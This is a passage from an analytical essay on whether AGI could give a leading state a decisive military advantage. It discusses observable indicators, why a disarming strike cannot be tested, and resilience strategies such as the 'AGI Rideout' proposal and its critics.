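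A vivid scenario can also make its assumptions seem better supported than they are. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes news coverage that treats AI companies' rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack as evidence that one is coming. Likewise, a game in which every countermeasure fails would not be evidence of how often real countermeasures fail.

### Signs in the field

Real weapons programs provide evidence that doesn't depend on a designer's assumptions, and outsiders can observe some of them. If AI speeds up the path from design to fielded hardware, average completion times will be slow to show it. Major American programs have taken about 11 years, so one that finishes in 2026 probably began around 2015, long before current AI. Analysts could learn more by checking whether new programs reach early milestones, such as a first flight, sooner than past programs of similar difficulty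 did. Difficulty matters because copying a simple drone was already quick.

Fearon thinks the most important military effects of AGI may come from whichever state uses it to make its defense industry radically more efficient. If so, a steep fall in the labor needed to build each missile would be a better warning than an impressive prototype. He expects a state's success at this to depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

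Analysts could also count how many of the leader's new weapons still work well a year after their first use. They could do this only during a war, and even then the follower may misunderstand what is happening. Fearon notes that when a military computer system fails, its owners may not know whether they or an enemy caused the failure. In peacetime, a follower with a working countermeasure has good reason to hide it.

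Cost-exchange ratios would be useful if analysts could get reliable prices, but governments often keep prices secret or subsidize production. Large orders and cheap drones can also reverse a ratio without AGI, so one reversal would prove little. The evidence would be stronger if the leader's costs kept falling much faster than the follower's across many kinds of weapons.

All these signs are biased toward weapons that governments don't mind revealing. A surprise attack with a single decisive weapon would depend on what Pimpale calls a covert capability, one that rivals could neutralize if they knew about it. The visible evidence might therefore favor the skeptics until the attack. Secrecy already limits the evidence on AI research itself. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment.

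### What no test can establish

A leader could never rehearse a disarming nuclear strike, and Fearon points out that the strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 independent steps all had to succeed, each would have to be 99.99 percent reliable for the strike to have a 90 percent chance of working. To show with 95 percent confidence that one step is that reliable, engineers would have to see it succeed about 30,000 times in a row. They could run that many tests on a computer chip, but hardly on an attack that destroys a submarine. Backup systems would lower the reliability each step needs, though they would need testing too.

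AGI could produce better simulations of the attack, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether its predictions were more accurate. That uncertainty makes a deliberate first strike less attractive to a cautious leader. It reassures the follower less, because a reckless leader might trust the simulation anyway.

Test results could affect the risk of war. In the same volume, Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI. If so, better measurements could calm those states. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. A false alarm from a noisy indicator could therefore do great harm.

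### Acting before the answer is known

A follower that waits for convincing evidence may get it too late. Suppose it recognizes the danger two years into the leader's military buildup and needs four more years to field new missile launchers. The follower would be safe after six years, but Pimpale thinks the leader could be ready to attack in two to five.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare now for whatever course AGI takes. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop the ability to counter rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union inspired this strategy. Frelinger and Mueller wrote it for a country that may well be the leader, but a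 follower would have even more reason to adopt it.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online critique, the plan includes an agency to develop countermeasures quickly and an intelligence center to watch for dangerous uses of AI. Mazarr recommends similar precautions, including dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure and preparing society to function when important systems fail. Many of these measures would help even if the skeptics were right, because ordinary hackers, accidents and wars would still threaten the same systems.

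The main objection is that adaptation could still be too slow. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, getting through the transition might only postpone a country's defeat. It also warns that new agencies often add delays. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue that the current American defense program cannot by itself provide security against rapidly emerging AI-enabled threats, and they want entirely new kinds of defenses alongside it.

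This objection is strongest against the plan to counter new weapons as they appear, since the leader may field them faster than any agency can respond. Shelters, spare parts and backup communications have less need to keep pace with the leader's research because they are already in place when a new weapon arrives. They could still fail if the leader found a weapon that bypassed them all.
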